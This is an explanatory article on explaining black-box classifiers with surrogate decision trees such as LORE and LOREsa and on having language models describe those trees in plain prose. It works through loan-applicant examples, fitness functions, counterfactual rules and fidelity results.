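# Explaining black-box classifiers in plain language with surrogate decision trees and language models

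## From black box to tree to text

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into "grant" and "deny" or flowers into species. Many accurate classifiers are black boxes. Users can enter a case and see the output, but the internal workings are secret or too complex for a person to follow. One way to explain such a classifier is to train a small decision tree to imitate it and then have a language model describe the tree in plain prose.

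Part of the demand for explanations is legal. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which since May 2018 has given people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them. A short list of conditions might help someone whose loan application has failed, but a neural network's millions of weights would not.

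### Trees and surrogates

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests. A case enters at the top, called the root, and passes through nodes that each hold one split condition, such as "salary above 10 coins a month". The result determines which branch the case takes next. The case ends at a leaf, which gives its class. The split conditions it met on the way form its path, and joining a path's conditions with "and" turns it into an if-then rule.

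*Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (Wilhelm and Zweig, 2024) gives a toy example of a bank whose customers are elves and ogres. Six elves and four ogres apply for credit, and half of each group earn more than 10 coins. The bank grants credit only to elves above that salary, so three applicants get it and seven don't. CART, a standard tree-building algorithm, chooses at each node the split that leaves the purest groups. The Gini index, one measure of impurity, is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. For all ten applicants, it is 1 − 0.3² − 0.7² = 0.42.

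Splitting on salary gives five low earners, all refused (impurity 0), and five high earners, three accepted and two refused (impurity 0.48). The average, weighted by group size, is 0.24. Splitting on species gives four ogres, all refused (impurity 0), and six elves, half of them accepted (impurity 0.5), for a weighted average of 0.30. Salary gives the lower average impurity, so the tree splits on salary at the root and then splits only the high earners on species. The finished tree has three leaves and reproduces all ten decisions.

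Decision trees are easy to read only when they are small. A complete tree with two branches at every node has 2^h leaves at height h. Each leaf gives one rule, so a tree of height 4 has 16 rules and a tree of height 12 has 4,096.

The toy tree is a surrogate because it was trained on the bank's decisions. A tree trained on records of who repaid their loans would be a rival classifier. A surrogate is meant to reproduce what the black box does, including its mistakes and prejudices. In the arrangement *Concept Tree* (2019) describes, the black box does the classifying in production and the surrogate tree only supplies the explanations.

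The idea goes back to the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a neural network and grows a decision tree from the answers. The trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases across four datasets. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction instead of imitating the whole model. LIME generates variations on the case, queries the black box on each, and fits a short linear formula to the answers, giving the closest variations the most weight. *Anchors* (2018), by the same team, replaces the formula with an if-then rule that almost always keeps the prediction the same (the threshold is 95%) however the other features vary. LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), also from 2018, combines a decision tree, as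 in TREPAN, with LIME's focus on a single case.

A local surrogate imitates the black box only around the case in question, while a global surrogate covers every possible input. Pedreschi and colleagues think that global surrogates, though more useful when they work, usually fail because global rule sets tend to be either too crude to match the black box or too complicated to read. Ribeiro and colleagues add in the Anchors paper that users of a global surrogate can't tell where it is reliable, and so draw wrong conclusions from it.

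The boundary between "grant" and "deny" may be very complicated overall, but close to any one applicant it is probably simple enough for a small tree to describe. The local approach relies on this assumption, which can fail. Even where it holds, a tree that is accurate near one applicant may not be accurate for applicants further away.

### The loan applicant

The standard example comes from the paper that introduced LORE. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, imagine an applicant who is 22, has no job, wants to borrow 10k and has no car. The outcome is "deny". LORE generates a neighbourhood, meaning a set of artificial applicants similar to this one, gets the black box's output for each, and fits a tree to the results. The explanation consists of three rules from that tree:

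- If age is 25 or less, job is none and the amount is more than 5k, then deny.
- If age is more than 25 and the amount is 5k or less, then grant.
- If job is clerk and the applicant has a car, then grant.

The rule for "deny" is the factual rule, the path the applicant follows through the tree. The two rules for "grant" are counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would make the same tree predict the other class. Each requires two changes. For example, the applicant would not satisfy the age-and-amount rule by turning 26 while still asking for 10k, or by asking for only 5k at age 22.

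It is very easy to misstate rules like these in prose, even for experts. In their one-sentence summary of the example, Guidotti and colleagues attribute the denial to an age "lower than 25", where the rule has 25 or less. They describe part of the remedy as "a smaller amount", where the rule has 5k or less. The sentence therefore leaves out an applicant who is exactly 25, and someone who follows it by reducing the request to 8k still doesn't meet the rule's condition. This is harmless in the paper because the formula is printed just above, but a customer who gets only the prose can't check it against the rule.

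### Two translations, two ways to fail

The method first fits a surrogate decision tree to the black box's behaviour. It then gives a language model the tree, or one of its paths, in a prompt and has the model describe it in text. Either step can introduce errors even if the other is perfect.

The toy bank shows how a surrogate tree can misrepresent its black box. Suppose a regulator wants explanations that customers can read and limits the tree to a single split. The tree splits on salary, and the leaf for high earners predicts "creditworthy", the majority class of its five members. This tree matches the bank's decisions on eight of the ten applicants. The two misses are the well-paid ogres, the customers the bank discriminates against. A language model could then describe the tree without error (creatures that earn more than 10 coins get credit) and still give the ogres a false account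 of why they were refused.

Wilhelm and Zweig prove a stronger result for a simple setting. An operator who chooses the sample used to build the surrogate can push the species split as far down the tree as they like, even if no ogre ever receives credit. The operator can therefore hide the discrimination below any depth limit announced in advance. LORE generates its own neighbourhood, which seems to prevent the operator from choosing the sample, but a local tree that stops too early can still miss a condition that matters.

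Even when the local tree matches the black box perfectly, the text can misstate the tree. For the loan applicant discussed earlier, a language model might write, "You would get the loan if you were over 25 or asked for no more than 5k." (The sentence is invented for illustration.) The thresholds and the direction of each change are right, but the rule requires both conditions, so "or" should be "and". A 22-year-old applicant who follows this explanation and reapplies for 5k may well be refused again.

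*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two risks in systems where a language model chooses explanation tools and puts their output into words. The draft can inherit a spurious pattern from the tool, or the language model can add a causal link of its own. The two risks also need different remedies, because better prompting can't repair a tree that misrepresents the bank's classifier, and fitting the tree to more artificial applicants won't correct a text that has "or" where it should have "and".

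### Fidelity, text faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity, the measure for the step from black box to tree, is how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the black box. Craven and Shavlik already measured it this way, as the percentage of test cases on which tree and network agree. A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which cases were scored. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review, records that local surrogates are usually scored on a neighbourhood of the case being explained. Guidotti and colleagues score this agreement with the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall, and separately check for a "hit", meaning that tree and black box agree on the applicant in question. A tree might agree with the black box on 95% of the neighbourhood but not on that applicant.

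*ReasonX* (2026) builds a reasoning tool on top of surrogate trees. It states explicitly that conclusions about the tree can stand in for conclusions about the black box only if we assume the tree has high fidelity.

A surrogate tree with perfect fidelity gives the same answers as the classifier, but may not match its reasons. In the toy bank, a tree that splits on species first and salary second classifies all ten applicants exactly as the salary-first tree does. "The bank looks at salary first" is true of only one of these trees, and the bank's decisions can't show which tree describes the bank better. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) report that researchers who infer reasoning from fidelity assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two trees are a small reason to doubt that assumption.

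Text faithfulness applies to the step from tree to text and measures whether the text's claims about conditions, directions and outcomes are true of the surrogate tree. Most authors use "faithfulness" for the match between an explanation and the model itself, but the narrower comparison has precedents. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) scores a narrative against the raw output of the explanation tool, checking the rank, sign and value it gives for each feature. *How good is my story?* (2024) adds the case in which a narrative is too vague for a reader to work out the rank or sign. The checklist for a tree is slightly different and includes thresholds, "and" versus "or", and the class at the leaf.

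In principle, the text's faithfulness to the tree is easier to establish than the tree's fidelity to the black box. The tree is small and fully visible, so a person or a program can definitively check every claim in the text against it. Investigators can only estimate fidelity from the queries they are able to make to the black box.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds to people, and it guarantees neither of the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and takes that explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the warning for language models, whose persuasive explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious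 correlations.

Explanations can be much more fluent than they are faithful. Kim and colleagues had language models explain the behaviour of game-playing programs in 41 scenarios. To score faithfulness, they drew predictions from each explanation and ran the program to see whether they came true. A language model on its own scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, as judged by another language model, but 0.14 for faithfulness, so fluency is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. The study used no surrogate trees, and its faithfulness score covers the whole chain from model to text, so we can't tell from it which step introduced the errors.

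Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. This argument is strong for the black box but much weaker for the step from tree to text, since a person who has the tree can check whether a sentence matches it. Without the tree, a reader can only judge whether the text is plausible.

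### How the errors add up

Readers mostly want to use an explanation to answer "what if" questions, such as what the black box would have done if the applicant had been older or had asked for less. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations with such questions. An observer predicts a model's answers on nearby cases with and without the explanation, and a faithful explanation should improve the predictions. The models tested are language models that explain themselves, with no tree in between, so the scores don't carry over to surrogate trees, but the "what if" claim is still a convenient unit for counting errors.

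In a made-up example, a batch of texts contains 100 "what if" claims. The tree is right about the black box for 90 of them, and the text is right about the tree for 90. If no claim fails at both steps, 80 are right at both. Any overlap between the failures raises that number, up to 90 if the same ten claims fail at both steps. If the errors are independent, the share is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Real errors are probably not independent, because the places where a black box behaves in a complicated way are likely to be hard both to fit and to describe.

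When there are only two classes, an error in the text can cancel an error in the tree. Suppose the tree wrongly predicts "grant" for a changed application, and the text misreports the tree's prediction as "deny". The text is then right about the black box by accident. If each step fails on 10% of claims and the errors are independent, this happens to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the claims, so comparing the texts directly with the black box would show 82% of claims to be correct. If the same 10% of claims failed at both steps, the comparison would show 100%, even though one claim in ten would misdescribe the tree.

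## How LORE fits a local tree and reads rules from it

LORE takes one case and a black box and returns one factual rule and a set of counterfactual rules. The version that Guidotti and colleagues published in 2018 does this in five steps:

1. Search for artificial cases that are close to the real one and that the black box puts in the same class.
2. Search again for close cases that the black box puts in the other class.
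3. Pool the results into one neighbourhood and train a decision tree on it, with the black box's answers as the labels.
4. Read off the path that the real case follows through the tree. This is the factual rule.
5. Go through the paths that end in the other class and keep those that require the fewest changes. These are the counterfactual rules.

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a recent survey, still describes LORE by this recipe.

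LORE's user must be able to query the black box as often as necessary. Guidotti and colleagues think this is realistic in a court case, or when a company stress-tests its own product. A rejected applicant who can reapply only once a month couldn't make enough queries. The user also needs to know which values each feature can take and, preferably, how common they are. The user doesn't need the black box's training data, and the black box can be a set of hand-written rules instead of a machine learning model. The 2018 version handles only tabular data and two classes.

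### Two searches for neighbours

Suppose someone generates 100 random variations on a rejected loan applicant and the bank's classifier denies 98 of them. A tree with a single leaf, "deny", would match the classifier 98% of the time without showing what the applicant could change. LIME generates its variations at random, and Guidotti and colleagues object that it ignores how the black box's outcomes are distributed around the case. LORE is designed to generate equal numbers from both classes. The single-leaf tree would then match the classifier only half the time, so the tree-building algorithm has to find splits that separate granted applicants from denied ones.

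To find the neighbours, LORE uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidates, scores them, recombines and randomly alters the best ones, and repeats. The score is called the fitness. LORE runs the search twice with two different fitness functions:

- same-label fitness(z) = I[b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]
- other-label fitness(z) = I[b(z) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

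Here x is the case to explain, z is a candidate neighbour, b(x) and b(z) are the black box's answers for them, and d(x, z) is the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. I[...] is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise.

The first term gives a candidate one point if it is in the class the search targets. The second adds as much as one more point, depending on how close the candidate is to x. The third subtracts a point from exact copies of x, so x scores 1 in the same-label search and 0 in the other-label search. Without this penalty, x would have the highest possible score in the same-label search, 2, and the search could return a neighbourhood full of identical applicants.

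A candidate in the wanted class (other than x itself) therefore always scores at least 1, and one in the wrong class always scores less than 1, so closeness only affects how candidates rank within a class. The best candidates in the same-label search are close to x, while those in the other-label search lie just across the black box's boundary, where it comes nearest to x. In an illustration with two features and a random forest (a classifier that combines many trees) as the black box, Guidotti and colleagues show that the genetic search puts many more cases near the boundary than uniform random sampling does.

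The distance has to handle both numbers and categories:

d(x, z) = (h/m) × SimpleMatch(x, z) + ((m − h)/m) × NormEuclid(x, z)

Of the m features, h are categorical. SimpleMatch, used as a distance, is the share of categorical features on which the two cases differ, and NormEuclid is a normalised Euclidean distance over the numerical features. The loan applicant has two categorical features (job and car) and two numerical ones (age and amount), so each part gets a weight of one half. A candidate who is identical to the applicant except for owning a car differs on one of the two categorical features and on no numerical feature, so the distance is ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = 0.25. If the bank still denies this candidate, the candidate scores 1.75 in the same-label search and 0.75 in the other-label search. If the bank grants the loan, the two scores swap.

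This measure doesn't account for how hard a change would be for the applicant. Going from no job to clerk counts as much as going from no job to surgeon. Guidotti and colleagues allow other distance functions, though the ones they tried made little difference to the results.

### Ten generations of artificial applicants

Each search starts with a population of copies of x. In every generation, LORE selects the fittest candidates, applies crossover to some and mutation to some, and scores the results. The 2018 settings are 10 generations, a crossover probability of 0.5 and a mutation probability of 0.2.

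Crossover takes two parents, picks two features at random and swaps the parents' values for them. For example, one parent might be a 22-year-old with no job who wants 10k and has no car, and the other a 40-year-old clerk who wants 3k and has a car. Swapping job and amount produces a 22-year-old clerk who wants 3k and has no car, and a 40-year-old with no job who wants 10k and has a car. Mutation replaces some of a candidate's values with random draws from each feature's distribution. In the paper's example, a 25-year-old clerk who wants 10k becomes a 27-year-old clerk who wants 7k.

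Crossover has no effect in the first generation, because swapping values between identical copies leaves them identical. Mutation introduces every new value and crossover only spreads those values into new combinations, so the distribution that mutation draws from matters a good deal. In their experiments, Guidotti and colleagues estimated this distribution from the test cases they were going to explain. Someone with only one case would need another source for it.

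They chose 10 generations because, on a dataset of German credit applicants, fitness had roughly levelled off by then. They chose a neighbourhood of 1,000 cases as a compromise between running time and how often the tree agreed with the black box on the case being explained. With 500 candidates in each search, 10 generations take about 10,000 queries per explanation. A year later, in *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues raised the crossover probability to 0.7 and kept the other settings the same.

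### From the neighbourhood to a factual rule

LORE trains the tree with an implementation of C4.5, which learns decision trees as CART does but measures impurity with entropy instead of the Gini index. This implementation gives a categorical feature one branch for each value, so a split on job can have branches for "none", "clerk" and every other occupation.

LORE then passes the real case down the finished tree and collects the split conditions along its path. These form the factual rule p → y, where p is the conditions joined by "and" and y is the class at the leaf. Each condition is a range. "Age 25 or less" means age between minus infinity and 25, and "job is none" is a range with one value. If the path tests a feature twice, LORE combines the ranges, so "25 or less" followed by "more than 17" becomes "more than 17 and at most 25".

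By construction, the case satisfies this rule, and the tree gives the class y to every other case that satisfies it. Guidotti and colleagues call the second property consistency.

However, y is the tree's answer, which may differ from the black box's. The fitness functions penalise copies of x, so x may not be among the cases that the tree learns from, and the 2018 algorithm has no step to check that the tree and the black box agree on it. If they disagree, LORE could explain why the bank refused a loan that it actually granted. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025), which describes a different surrogate method, defines an explanation as valid if and only if the surrogate gives the same answer as the black box for that case.

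The complete explanation is a pair, e = ⟨r, Φ⟩, where r is the factual rule and Φ is the set of counterfactual rules.

### Counting failed conditions

To find the counterfactual rules, LORE lists every path in the tree that ends in the other class. For each path, it counts the conditions that the case fails. It keeps the path with the lowest count, including any ties.

The 2019 paper works through an example with another loan applicant, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car. The tree first splits on whether the applicant is 25 or younger. In that younger group, it tests whether a clerk's income is above 900 and whether an employer's age is above 17. Applicants over 25 get the loan if their income is above 1,500 or if they have a car. The clerk's path gives the factual rule: if age is 25 or less, job is clerk and income is 900 or less, then deny. Four other paths in the tree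 lead to "grant".

| Path to "grant" | Conditions the applicant fails | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Age 25 or less, clerk, income above 900 | income | 1 |
| Age above 17 and at most 25, employer | job | 1 |
| Age above 25, income 1,500 or less, has a car | age, car | 2 |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | age, income | 2 |

The lowest count is 1, so LORE keeps the first two paths and drops the others. (The 2018 paper has a similar example but prints "deny" as the outcome of both counterfactual rules, where it should have "grant". The 2019 version corrects this.)

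The jobless applicant who wants 10k received two counterfactual rules because the rules tie at two unmet conditions each. The applicant fails both age and amount in one rule, and both job and car in the other. LORE keeps both rules as long as no path to "grant" has fewer unmet conditions.

The 2018 paper is inconsistent about whether such a path exists. While explaining the notation, it says that raising the applicant's age above 25 would be enough to change the tree's answer to "grant". If that were true, the applicant would fail only one condition on the path for a 26-year-old with the same job, amount and car. LORE would then keep that path and discard both of the rules the paper prints.

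Counting conditions is a crude measure of effort. Raising an income from 800 to 901 counts the same as raising it to 50,000 if each change satisfies one failed condition. The count also ignores whether a change is possible. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 26-year-old who misses the condition "age 25 or less" by only a year but cannot become younger.

### The conditions that go missing in print

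The table lists complete paths, but the 2019 paper shortens the counterfactual rules to the conditions that have to change and omits those the applicant already meets. The first rule becomes "if income is above 900, then grant" and the second becomes "if job is employer, then grant".

Neither holds as a general rule for the tree. The tree outputs "deny" for a 30-year-old clerk with no car and an income of 1,000, even though that income is above 900. It also outputs "deny" for a 16-year-old employer. This can matter even to the applicant in the example. If the 22-year-old clerk reaches an income of 1,000 next year, the tree will output "grant". If it takes four years, the clerk will be 26, a different branch will apply, and an income of 1,000 without a car will no longer be enough.

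The two rules for the jobless applicant must also have been shortened, or they don't come from one tree. Every case in a tree ends at exactly one leaf, so the same person can't fit two different paths. But a 30-year-old clerk with a car who asks for 5k satisfies both rules as printed. If the first rule carries over "job is none" from the factual rule, the conflict disappears, because the clerk no longer satisfies it.

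The shortening follows from the formal definition. Guidotti and colleagues define a counterfactual as a set of changes, δ, and the counterfactual rule as p[δ] → y′. Here p[δ] is the original conditions p with the ranges in δ written over them, and y′ is the other class. For example, overwriting "age 25 or less, job is none" with "age above 25" gives "age above 25, job is none". LORE doesn't need to compute δ, because it reads the whole path from the tree, but the printed examples are much closer to δ than to the complete rule. A prose version of these rules should start from the complete path, or at least say that everything else about the applicant stays the same.

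In the introduction to their 2019 paper, Guidotti and colleagues say it is easy to construct narratives from logic rules for users with varied expertise. But at the end they list the same task as future work and call it "a fascinating challenge".

### LOREsa: five trees merged into one

LORE's searches are random, so two runs on the same applicant produce different neighbourhoods. Decision trees are sensitive to small changes in their training data, so the two runs may yield different trees and rules. An applicant who gets different reasons for the same decision has little cause to believe either. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*, which introduced LOREsa, short for "stable and actionable" LORE.

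LOREsa generates five neighbourhoods instead of one and trains a CART tree on each. This borrows from bagging, a standard technique in which many trees, each trained on a different sample, vote on the answer. The vote is steadier than any single tree. Suppose the five trees split income at 860, 880, 900, 930 and 970, and each predicts "grant" above its own threshold. A majority predicts "grant" as soon as income passes 900. A single run of LORE might have given the applicant any of the five figures, while the majority's threshold moves only if the middle one does. (The numbers are invented.)

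But LORE reads a rule from a path through a tree, and a vote among five trees has no single path. LOREsa therefore merges the five trees into one, using a method by Fan and colleagues. The method takes a condition for a branch at the root, keeps only the nodes in each of the five trees that are compatible with that condition, and merges these reduced trees in the same way until each region has one class. It then prunes any split whose leaves all have the same class. The merging is lossless, meaning that the merged tree gives every case the same class as the five trees' vote. LOREsa then extracts rules from the merged tree the same way LORE does from its single tree.

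Guidotti and colleagues also tried a version without merging, in which each of the five trees labels its own neighbourhood and a new tree learns from all five sets together. They preferred merging because it gave more stable explanations and shorter rules.

Unlike the 2018 algorithm, LOREsa also checks whether its merged tree agrees with the black box on x. If it doesn't, LOREsa starts again, which happened in 0.4% of cases. A factual rule from LOREsa therefore always explains the class that the black box gave x.

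The fitness functions are new as well, and LOREsa minimises them:

- same-label fitness(z) = I + d(x, z) + l(x, z)
- other-label fitness(z) = I + d(x, z) + (1 − l(x, z))

Here I is infinite for an exact copy of x and 0 for anything else, which rules out copies. The new term l compares the class probabilities that the black box assigns to x and to z, and is close to 0 when the probabilities are similar. If the black box gives only a class, l is 0 for the same class and 1 for a different one, much as in the 2018 functions.

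Probabilities give the search more information than class labels do. Under the 2018 functions, an artificial applicant whose probability of denial has dropped from 90% to 55% scores no higher for the drop, because the class is still "deny". Under the new functions, the other-label search gives that applicant a higher score for being closer to approval.

This has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. With the 2018 functions, any candidate in the wanted class scored better than any candidate outside it, but this no longer holds with the new functions as printed. Suppose the black box gives x a 90% probability of denial. One candidate, at distance 0.05, has a 60% probability of denial. Another, at distance 0.35, has a 40% probability, so the black box grants the loan. With the cosine distance that LOREsa uses for l, their other-label scores are about 0.94 and 0.99. Lower is better, so the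 search ranks the applicant who is still denied above the one who gets the loan. The paper describes its neighbourhoods as balanced between the classes, but the formulas alone don't guarantee this.

LOREsa uses 500 candidates per search, 20 generations, a crossover probability of 0.7 and a mutation probability of 0.5. It runs two searches for each of five neighbourhoods, so an explanation takes about 100,000 queries, ten times as many as in the 2018 version. Guidotti and colleagues suggest a search that makes fewer queries for black boxes that limit them, but leave it to future work. They also acknowledge that the artificial cases, like those of the original LORE, may ignore correlations such as the one between age and education, because mutation draws each feature independently. Part of the tree may then describe how the black box classifies people with unrealistic combinations of features.

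### Changes the applicant can't make

To make LOREsa's counterfactuals "actionable", the user supplies a list of constraints, U. A constraint can fix a feature at its current value (sex) or let it change in only one direction (age can only increase). LOREsa discards counterfactual rules that violate a constraint before it looks for those with the fewest changes, so it can choose a rule with two changes over a rule with one impossible change.

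The 2022 paper reuses the tree with four "grant" paths but replaces job with sex. The applicant is now a 22-year-old man with an income of 800. Without constraints, he gets two counterfactual rules, one requiring an income above 900 and the other requiring him to be a woman. If sex is constrained to stay the same, only the income rule is left.

As printed, the test for this is too strict. It requires a rule's conditions to logically imply the constraints on the features that the rule mentions. "Age 25 or less" doesn't imply "age is 22", so fixing this man's age at 22 would also eliminate the income rule, even though he already meets its age condition. The test is presumably meant to be weaker and exclude only rules that require a forbidden change.

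Which constraints make sense depends on who is asking. Guidotti and colleagues discuss a classifier that predicts reoffending and a counterfactual rule under which it would rate the defendant low-risk if he were white. The rule is useless as advice to the defendant, but a judge deciding whether to trust the classifier may find it the most important line in the explanation. Similarly, holding the applicant's sex fixed in the loan example removes the plainest sign that the tree treats women differently. The factual rule still includes "sex is male", but a reader has to notice it and work out what it implies.

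LOREsa can also handle more than two classes, and it can explain image and text classifiers by treating each image patch or word as a feature that is either present or absent.

### From local rules to a global set

A collection of explanations of single cases doesn't describe the whole classifier. The 2018 paper left combining them for later work, and Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) combined them in *GLocalX*. GLocalX starts with each local rule as its own set. It measures the similarity of two sets as the number of records both cover divided by the number at least one covers, and merges the most similar pair. It keeps the merged set only if this doesn't worsen the score on the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards both accuracy and simplicity. When no further merger passes this test, it filters out the rules with low fidelity.

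GLocalX takes only factual rules as input, so its global set has no counterfactual rules. The merged rules are meant to be more general than the originals, so they can cover cases that no local tree was fitted to. A local rule always holds for the tree it came from, but the only evidence for a merged rule is its measured fidelity. *CFIRE* (2025) also builds a global set of rules for each class, but it can start from any local method that marks which features mattered for a prediction.

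Setzu and colleagues retell the jobless applicant example with a factual rule that includes "age 25 or more". The applicant is 22, so the rule doesn't cover the case it is supposed to explain. A program could catch this kind of slip by checking that each case satisfies every condition in its factual rule.

### What a counterfactual rule guarantees

In the surrogate tree, a case that meets all the conditions of a counterfactual rule, including those the original case already met, always ends at a leaf of the other class. But LORE doesn't query the black box when it extracts the rule, so a change that flips the tree's answer may not flip the black box's. The only way to find out is to query the black box with the changed case.

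LORE can turn each counterfactual rule into a counterfactual case by changing the original case so that each feature that fails a condition moves just past the nearest bound. For the clerk with an income of 800, this gives the same clerk with an income slightly above 900. The method keeps the change as small as possible, but it also puts the new case right next to the tree's threshold, where a small error in that threshold is most likely to cause a wrong prediction. If the bank's real threshold were 950, the tree could agree with the bank on nearly the whole neighbourhood and still be wrong about this applicant. This may partly explain why the tree and black box agreed on only 58.8% of counterfactual cases in the 2018 tests. The 2019 paper reports this agreement for two of its three datasets, at about 78% and 87%.

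LOREsa adds the missing query. It submits the counterfactual case to the black box and returns the case only if the answer changes. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't remove the rule behind a failed case. If the clerk with an income just above 900 fails the test, LOREsa withholds that example, but the algorithm as written keeps the rule "income above 900" in the explanation. A language model that receives only the rules would get no indication that one of them had failed.

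Even a successful query confirms only one of the many cases a rule covers. Testing the whole rule means comparing the tree with the black box on many cases that satisfy it. The 2018 paper does this for the neighbours that the counterfactual rules cover. *ReasonX* lets the user attach the black box to the surrogate tree so the program can compute the fidelity of each contrastive rule, its equivalent of a counterfactual rule.

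The claim that a counterfactual rule is minimal is also about the tree. For the jobless applicant, both rules require two changes, but the bank's classifier might grant the loan after only one. Querying the suggested case, a 26-year-old who asks for 5k, wouldn't reveal this because it includes both changes. That would take two more queries, one for a 26-year-old who still wants 10k and one for a 22-year-old who wants only 5k. If the bank grants either loan, a text that accurately reports the tree's "and" would still overstate what the applicant must change.

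## Computational experiments on how closely the tree follows the black box

LORE's rules always hold for the surrogate tree, but hold for the black box only to the extent that the two agree. In LORE's first tests, the tree and the black box agreed almost perfectly over the whole neighbourhood, but much less often where the counterfactual rules applied.

### The 2018 tests of LORE

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three public datasets. Adult has 48,842 records showing whether a person earns more than 50K. Compas shows whether the COMPAS scoring algorithm rated each of over 10,000 defendants as high risk. German lists 1,000 people as good or bad creditors. They used 80% of each dataset to train three black boxes: a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a boundary that can be curved. They then used LORE to explain the black boxes'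 answers for the other 20%.

They compared tree and black box in five ways. The table gives averages over all datasets and black boxes, with standard deviations.

| Measure | Cases on which tree and black box are compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | All neighbours | 0.993 ± 0.04 |
| Hit | The case being explained | 0.962 ± 0.19 |
| l-fidelity | Neighbours that the factual rule covers | 0.959 ± 0.19 |
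| cl-fidelity | Neighbours that the counterfactual rules cover | 0.756 ± 0.40 |
| c-hit | The counterfactual case built from a rule | 0.588 ± 0.42 |

The two hit measures are shares of matching answers, and the other three are F1 scores. Fidelity is the highest figure, but it comes from the easiest test. Guidotti and colleagues compute it on the same neighbours that the tree learned from, so a tree could score well by memorising them. The hit rate is a fairer test because LORE's search penalises copies of the case being explained, so the tree usually wasn't trained on that case.

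The counterfactual rules' scores average 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.40. For scores between 0 and 1 with that average, the standard deviation can be at most 0.43, and only when every score is exactly 0 or 1. Most explanations must therefore have scored close to 1 or close to 0. Most applicants got counterfactual rules that held almost everywhere they applied, but a sizeable minority got rules that largely failed. The same reasoning suggests that a few percent of the factual rules failed almost completely.

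Guidotti and colleagues also replaced the genetic search with four simpler ways of making a neighbourhood. The simplest takes the 100 test cases closest to the one being explained, and it gave a fidelity of 0.855 and a c-hit of 0.349. The best adds random cases and then duplicates some until the classes balance. They report that LORE beat all four, but this last method had a slightly higher hit rate (0.968). LORE's clearest advantage was on counterfactual cases, where no alternative had a c-hit above 0.501.

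A further comparison used one global tree, fitted to all the test cases at once. On the German data, its fidelity, measured by F1, was only 0.571, against 0.988 for LORE's local trees. This gap is misleading because F1 can be much lower than the hit rate, the share of matching answers, when one class is rare. The global tree's hit rate on the same people was 0.880, not far below LORE's 0.925. For example, if the black box labels 30 of 200 applicants as bad risks, and the tree finds 16 of them but wrongly adds 10 others, the two agree on 88% of applicants, yet F1 is 0.571. (The counts are invented to fit the two published averages.) LORE's neighbourhoods contain both classes in equal numbers, so its trees avoid this problem. The local trees' smaller size is a more convincing advantage. They averaged about five levels on the German and Compas data, while the global tree for Compas had twelve.

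Against LIME, Guidotti and colleagues compared hit rates. They let LIME use between two and ten features and kept its best score.

| Black box | German (LORE / LIME) | Compas (LORE / LIME) | Adult (LORE / LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.925 / 0.880 | 0.941 / 0.826 | 0.901 / 0.824 |
| Neural network | 0.980 / 1.00 | 0.987 / 0.902 | 0.918 / 0.998 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 / 0.966 | 0.997 / 0.900 | 0.985 / 0.987 |

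LORE did better in six of the nine pairings, including all three with a random forest. LIME did better in the other three, with a large lead for the neural network on Adult. LIME's agreement with the black box varied much more from case to case than LORE's.

LORE's rules were about as precise as those of Anchors, and each covered a larger share of the people whose classifications were to be explained. To measure stability, Guidotti and colleagues ran both methods ten times on the same case and compared the features in the resulting rules using the Jaccard coefficient. This is the number of features that two rules share divided by the number that at least one of them uses. For example, a rule that uses age, job and income scores 2/3 when compared with one that uses only age and income. For the support vector machine, LORE scored 0.82 and Anchors 0.32 on the German dataset, but on Compas they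 scored 0.71 and 0.70.

This score ignores thresholds. "Income above 860" and "income above 970" count as the same rule because both use income, even though an applicant who earns 900 satisfies only the first.

### Repeated runs

Later work weakens the case for LORE's stability, because *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) shows that Anchors, the method LORE outperformed, is itself unstable. When the researchers altered a case 50 times by amounts too small to change the prediction, Anchors returned between about 7 and 14 different rules on average, depending on the dataset. On Compas it returned 7 even when they altered nothing. The paper's own method averaged between 1.1 and 1.5.

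*Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020) compares explanation methods on classifiers that detect Android malware. LORE performed poorly, and any two runs with the same model and settings gave considerably different results. The paper attributes this to the instability of decision trees and adds that LORE's trees ignore correlations between features. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) covers LIME, Anchors, LORE and SHAP, which uses game theory to divide a prediction among the features. All four had relatively high fidelity, but none was "remarkably stable" when the benchmark compared explanations of similar cases.

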